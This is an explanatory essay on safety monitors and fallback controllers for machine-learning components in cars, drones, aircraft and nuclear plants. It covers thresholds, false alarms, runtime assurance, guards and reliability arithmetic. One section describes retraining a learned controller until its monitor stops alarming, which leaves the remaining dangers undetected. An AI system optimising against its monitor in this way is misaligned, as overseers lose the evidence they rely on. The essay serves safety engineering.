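If the object is 110 metres away, gentle braking, a handover to the human driver and automatic hard braking will all work. At 60 metres, only automatic hard braking will, so a late warning leaves only the harshest response. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that emergency braking can itself cause severe harm if the system triggers it wrongly. They also list the fallback to a human operator among the uncertain parts of an AI system, and a driver looking at a phone may need more than three seconds to respond.

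With more warning, the system can use a milder response that also gives it better information. The National Academies give the example of a vision system that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object. Halving the speed also cuts the distance needed for gentle braking from 100 metres to 25.

Stopping can be a safe fallback for a nuclear reactor, which can shut down, but not for an aircraft in mid-air. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an alarm as turning a malfunction into a loss of function, which can also be dangerous. If stopping is unsafe, another part of the system has to take over, and it must work in the conditions that caused the alarm.

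### Thresholds and false alarms

A simple rule for the threshold compares two costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is dangerous, $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of acting on a dangerous output, and $c_{\text{false}}$ the cost of an unnecessary intervention. If intervening always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

$$p\,c_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{miss}} + c_{\text{false}}}.$$

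If an accident is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, the system should intervene when the probability of an accident exceeds about 0.1%. Unnecessary slowing does less harm than unnecessary emergency braking, so a car can use a lower threshold for slowing down. The rule needs a well-calibrated probability. If the true risk is 0.2% but the monitor reports 0.02%, the car will not respond even though the risk is above the threshold.

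A wrong output isn't always dangerous. Misreading a sign on a parallel road may have no consequences, while a small error in a cyclist's position may be fatal. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing monitors because they detect mispredictions instead of violations of the whole system's safety requirements. To predict such violations, a monitor also needs information about the context, such as the weather and the paths of nearby vehicles.

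Dangerous outputs are usually rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one output in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of the dangerous outputs and 2% of the rest. The first row of the table shows the result for a million outputs, and the other rows each change one assumption.

| Case | Dangerous outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged | False alarms as a share of all alarms |
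|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 900 of 1,000 | 19,980 of 999,000 | 96% |
| Monitor flags only 0.1% of safe outputs | 900 of 1,000 | 999 of 999,000 | 53% |
| Fog makes 1 output in 20 dangerous | 45,000 of 50,000 | 19,000 of 950,000 | 30% |

In the original case, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 4.3%. By the cost rule, acting on the alarm is worthwhile if a missed danger is more than about 22 times as harmful as an unnecessary intervention. Slowing down probably meets that condition on most roads, but braking hard in dense traffic may not. The fog row assumes that fog doesn't change the monitor's error rates, which is unlikely if the monitor uses the same camera as the model.

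*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes reporting three quantities: the safety benefit of the monitor, the hazard that remains, and the loss of performance it causes. In the original case, these roughly correspond to the 900 dangers caught, the 100 missed and the 19,980 unnecessary interventions. To calculate them, engineers have to state how each kind of error affects future hazards and performance. The three quantities are more useful than a single AUROC because a hospital and a car maker could reasonably choose different thresholds for the same monitor.

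One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two flags in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent from one moment to the next, it would flag a safe situation twice 0.04% of the time and a dangerous one 81% of the time. False alarms would then make up a third of all alarms. But a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next one too, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting also leaves less time to respond.

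### Alarms that nobody acts on

At one output per second, the original monitor would raise about 75 alarms an hour, of which three would be real. A driver who receives so many false alarms has good reason to check each one before acting, and may eventually ignore them. If the driver responds to only half of the alarms, the monitor's 90% detection rate protects against 45% of dangers. If a less sensitive monitor detected 70% of dangers and the driver responded to 95% of its alarms, it would protect against about 67%.

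Designers can also build a system that disregards its own alarms. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that landed safely in Amsterdam in February 2005 after losing power in two engines. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Both computers that controlled the fuel pumps had faults, and the one in charge could not transmit its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer disregarded its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer had more sensor data than the separate device.

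Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. This monitor could raise an alarm early in the flight and seems unlikely to raise false ones. Adjusting a threshold only trades missed dangers against false alarms, but measuring a more suitable quantity can reduce both.

A false alarm is most harmful when the fallback removes something the crew needs. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible. Such readings were taken as a sign of a failed data connection and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays. But the readings were correct, because the aircraft was in a series of stalls. The monitor involved no machine learning, yet its rule failed under a kind of distribution shift. The stalls that triggered the false alarm also made losing the instruments especially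 dangerous.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

A system can switch to a simple, verified controller instead of relying on a person. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement in the 1990s under the name Simplex, and engineers now often call it runtime assurance. A complex controller normally operates the system, a simple controller can keep it safe, and a monitor decides when to switch. The complex controller can be a neural network of any quality, provided the monitor always switches in time.

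The monitor must therefore switch while the simple controller can still recover, which is earlier than the moment of danger. Suppose a drone must stay inside a permitted area. It flies at up to 20 metres per second, the simple controller can slow it by 4 metres per second each second, and checking and switching take half a second. If the navigation system can be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor must switch when the measured distance to the boundary is no less than

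$$20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 4} + 3 = 63 \text{ metres.}$$

The calculation also assumes that the simple controller can brake that hard in the strongest wind the drone will meet. Rueß and Burton express a similar requirement for emergency braking as

$$EB(S) \subseteq S,$$

where $S$ is the set of states that engineers know to be safe. Braking from any state in $S$ must lead to another state in $S$. If a dangerous state is in $S$ by mistake, a correct proof about braking won't prevent an accident.

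The drone's monitor needs only position and speed, which conventional navigation can supply without machine learning. A car's monitor also needs the positions of pedestrians. If it gets these from the learned model it is meant to check, the monitor will allow the car to drive towards a pedestrian the model has missed.

### Guards that place little trust in learned parts

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can understand neural networks well enough to assure them directly, so they want a system's safety to depend on learned components as little as possible. They propose surrounding these components with guards, which check the system's behaviour and intervene when a check fails. They judge a guarded design largely by how the guard gets its information about the world.

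| Arrangement | Bloomfield and Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|
| Guard checks actions against the main system's learned picture of the world | Not assurable, because any error in the picture misleads both |
| Guard has a separate learned picture of the world | Not assurable, because either picture could be wrong |
| Two different learned perception systems contribute to one shared picture | Weakly assurable |
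| Conventional guard does not use machine learning | Assurable, but may intervene too often or too abruptly |
| Learned guard and conventional backup together | Assurable through the backup, with fewer abrupt interventions |

They favour the last arrangement and compare it to a nuclear plant, where the normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects some problems, and a shutdown system intervenes if these fail. The limitation system need not meet the highest standard of assurance, because its purpose is to make disruptive shutdowns rare. Similarly, if a car's main network misclassifies an obstacle as a cardboard box and the car prepares to drive over it, a simple radar-based backup might brake hard at the last moment. A learned guard that detects the obstruction earlier could change lanes instead.

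However, if a learned guard handles 95% of dangers, the 5% that reach the backup may be unusually difficult, and the backup may fail on them more often than it did in tests. Engineers would therefore need to test the backup on dangers that the learned guard missed.

Conventional guards may also detect too few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with side collisions at junctions, and a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. But a car has only a few emergency responses, mainly braking and swerving, so a last-second guard may not need to identify the cause of the danger.

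Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several conventional guards, each designed for particular conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a motorway guard could use cameras without AI to look further ahead and adjust the speed. Something then has to recognise the conditions and select the right guard. The National Academies warn that a detector of operating conditions will also make errors if it relies on machine learning, for example to recognise fog. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by simplifying the task. For example, an automated shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles in mixed traffic.

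For ordinary cars, the success of this approach depends mainly on whether sensing without machine learning can detect enough hazards without too many false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is difficult. Their argument is strongest for systems like the drone, where a simple measurement can show whether the system is safe.

### Why a probability of perfection can multiply a failure rate

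A conventional guard can also make the safety argument easier. Littlewood and Rushby considered the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might consider it possibly perfect, meaning it may have no design fault that could ever cause a critical failure.

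Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

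If $p_A$ is 0.001 and $p_B$ is 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because they concern different things. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two urns. Each ball in the first urn is a demand that might occur, and it is black if A fails on that demand. Each ball in the second is a program that B's development process might have produced, and it is black if that program is flawed. The draw from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other.

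When both channels are described by ordinary failure rates, each demand tests both, and a difficult demand can make both fail. This produces the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula. If A fails on 0.1% of demands and B on 1%, both could fail together on as many as 0.1% of demands, 100 times the product of the rates. A 1% probability of imperfection is a much stronger claim than a 1% failure rate, because it means being 99% sure that B will never fail.

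The result helps little with learned monitors. A monitor that misses 10% of dangerous outputs is certainly imperfect, so $p_B = 1$ and the bound is no better than $p_A$. It may still prevent many accidents, but estimating how many requires evidence about joint failures.

### What assessors still have to doubt

The formula treats both probabilities as known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and one misunderstanding could affect both. For example, suppose the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers misunderstood the safety requirements:

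| Possibility | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | $p_A \times p_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements understood | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Requirements misunderstood | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average | 0.00505 | 0.0505 | 0.0005 |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.00026, half the correct value. Littlewood and Rushby handle shared doubts of this kind by adding a term $C$, the probability of a problem common to both channels:

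$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + P_A P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's estimates. They suggest a value of $10^{-5}$ for $C$, which matches a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause failures. With $P_A = 0.001$ and $P_B = 0.01$, the bound becomes two in 100,000. Proving B correct with a hundred times more confidence would lower it only to about one in 100,000, because the shared doubts would remain.

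For a monitor that checks a continuously operating system, the corresponding limit on the rate of undetected failures is

$$M_1 + F_A P_{B1}.$$

Here $F_A$ is the failure rate of the main system, $P_{B1}$ the probability that the monitor is not a perfect detector of those failures, and $M_1$ the rate of failures caused by shared parts, such as sensors. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 0.1% probability of being imperfect. The product of the two is one undetected failure in 10 million hours. If a shared sensor causes one failure per million hours, that is ten times the product, and better monitoring software would hardly help.

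Testing alone may not support a claim of perfection either. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program that passes a long series of tests could be perfect or could just fail extremely rarely. Under their most cautious assumptions, even infinitely many successes would not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore introduce quasi-perfection, a failure rate so low that failure is unlikely during the system's life. For a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years, a failure probability of about one in 10,000 per demand gives a 99% chance of no failures. Quasi-perfection is easier to support than perfection, but it adds up to $10^{-4}$ to the bound on the system's failure probability, ten times the $10^{-5}$ in the Sizewell-style example, so stronger claims about the system need a stricter definition of quasi-perfection.

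Tests support stronger safety claims when combined with evidence about the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that $n$ hours without a failure give only about even odds of another $n$ hours without one if engineers know nothing else about the system. With strong prior evidence that the system has no critical faults, the same test can support a prediction for about $10n$ hours. Engineers could test a conventional system for 10,000 hours to support its first 100,000 hours of use, then use the operating record to justify the next period. They may not be able to do this for a neural network, because they lack the prior evidence.

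### Training until the monitor is quiet

Further training of a learned controller can make its safety monitor less effective, even if the monitor itself doesn't change. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) found this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, where they simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor that could trigger emergency action. In some cases, further training could make the controller safer but the car as a whole less safe. The simulation shows that this effect is possible, but not how common it is in real cars.

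This can happen when developers use the monitor's alarms to guide training. Suppose a controller creates 1,000 dangerous situations during a long test, and the monitor detects 900. Developers retrain the controller until the alarms stop. This removes the 900 detected situations, leaves the other 100, and introduces 50 new ones that the monitor also misses.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
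|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations created by the controller | 1,000 | 150 |
| Detected by the monitor | 900 | 0 |
| Undetected | 100 | 150 |

The controller now creates far fewer dangerous situations, but the monitor detects none of them. If every detected danger ends safely, the retrained car is more dangerous than the old one. The monitor's 90% detection rate from the first test no longer applies, and a lack of alarms is no longer evidence of safety.

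Tuning the monitor can have a similar effect. To reduce false alarms, developers might train it to accept cases that the model classifies as safe, but it would then learn some of the model's mistakes. A better approach is to keep at least one check out of the development process and measure the monitor's miss rate again for each new version of the model. The National Academies expect systems in changing environments to need regular retraining as they encounter new kinds of objects and events, so developers would have to repeat this measurement regularly.

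### The National Academies' research agenda

A National Academies committee contrasts the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common requirement of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, because the classifier's accuracy is measured per image and aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is per flight hour. But the gap is so large that it is still reasonable to conclude, as the committee does, that existing machine-learning methods can't close it alone. The committee suggests adding safeguards such as radar and lidar, or using a model's uncertainty estimate to decide when the system needs such a safeguard.

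The agenda lists ten research gaps, several of which affect independent risk estimates. The National Academies call for general ways to represent and calibrate uncertainty about complex predictions, such as the future paths of all the vehicles around a car. They also want methods that prevent or detect reliance on misleading cues, which a model and its monitor could both learn from the same data. Another gap is that researchers mostly test models in isolation and have largely neglected resilience, a system's ability to perform or recover in conditions nobody predicted.

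Bloomfield and Rushby want to rely on learned components as little as possible, whereas the committee also calls for redesigning them to maintain verified accuracy throughout their intended conditions. The two approaches are compatible, but they require different proofs. An engineer with a conventional guard has to prove that it detects the relevant hazards, while an engineer without one has to prove something similar about a neural network. The committee describes current verification methods as orders of magnitude short of what the largest perception models require.

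### What rules and standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, allows engineers to divide a strict safety requirement between redundant parts only if they show that the parts are sufficiently independent, which includes analysing common-cause failures. That standard covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from performance limits, such as those of a camera that works as designed but produces poor images in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on both standards for AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough.

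Littlewood and Rushby note that aviation rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, which is one reason aircraft have so many redundant systems. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants whether the remaining risk warrants an extra layer of protection. One option is to monitor the AI's output and switch to a conventional backup when necessary.

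The EU AI Act is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lets developers achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but it sets no test of whether a backup fails independently. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. Article 15 will not apply directly to most AI safety components in cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. The EU must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

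The National Academies consider it essential to coordinate general AI rules with each industry's standards and conclude that safety-critical machine learning still needs new standards, regulations and testing methods.
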